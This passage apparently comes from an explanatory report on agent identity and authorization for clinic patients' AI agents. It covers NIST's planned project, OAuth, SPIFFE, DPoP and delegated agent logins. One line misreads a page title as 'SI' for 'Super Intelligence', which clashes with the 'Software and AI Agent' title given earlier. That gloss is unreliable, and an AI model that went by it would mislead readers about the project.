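A clinic that wants to give agents their own logins has little official guidance. In early 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support secure agents that work across different systems, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a related project. Its questions include how an agent could prove its authority to act for someone, and how a log could connect the agent's actions to that person.

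They propose building on existing standards such as OAuth, the system behind the access tokens that clinics issue, and SPIFFE, which gives a running program a cryptographic identity that other software can check. With such an identity, the clinic's log could record that an agent cancelled the scan on the woman's behalf, whereas today it would record only that she cancelled it.

But the project concentrates on agents inside organisations. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources for now, though later stages could cover individuals' agents. The woman's agent belongs to an individual and is external to a clinic, so the first results will probably not apply to it directly.

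In *Back to the Future*, NIST explains that an organisation has little control over a consumer's agent and may mistake it for the consumer if it signs in with the consumer's password. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to give agents their own credentials and link them to their users, but this work is at an early stage. NIST argues that the secure method also has to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords.

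One improvement already available is DPoP, a standard that ties an access token to a secret key. An ordinary token works for anyone who has it, but with DPoP the software must prove with each request that it holds the key. If the woman's credential proxy kept that key, a thief who copied only the token could not use it. An attacker who controlled the agent could still send requests through the proxy.

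NIST's demonstration project is still at the planning stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November 10 conference talk, calls the project "planned" and says its concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), has a summary of the comments and invites more. Maiti wrote in March that no published regulatory guidance dealt specifically with the security of autonomous agents in healthcare.

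Many portals already let patients give a relative a separate login, and clinics could offer a similar one for agents without waiting for a standard. It could let the agent read results and request appointments, require the woman's approval for anything else, and expire after a year. The login wouldn't prove the agent was following her wishes, but staff would know they were dealing with software, and she could cancel its access without changing her own password.
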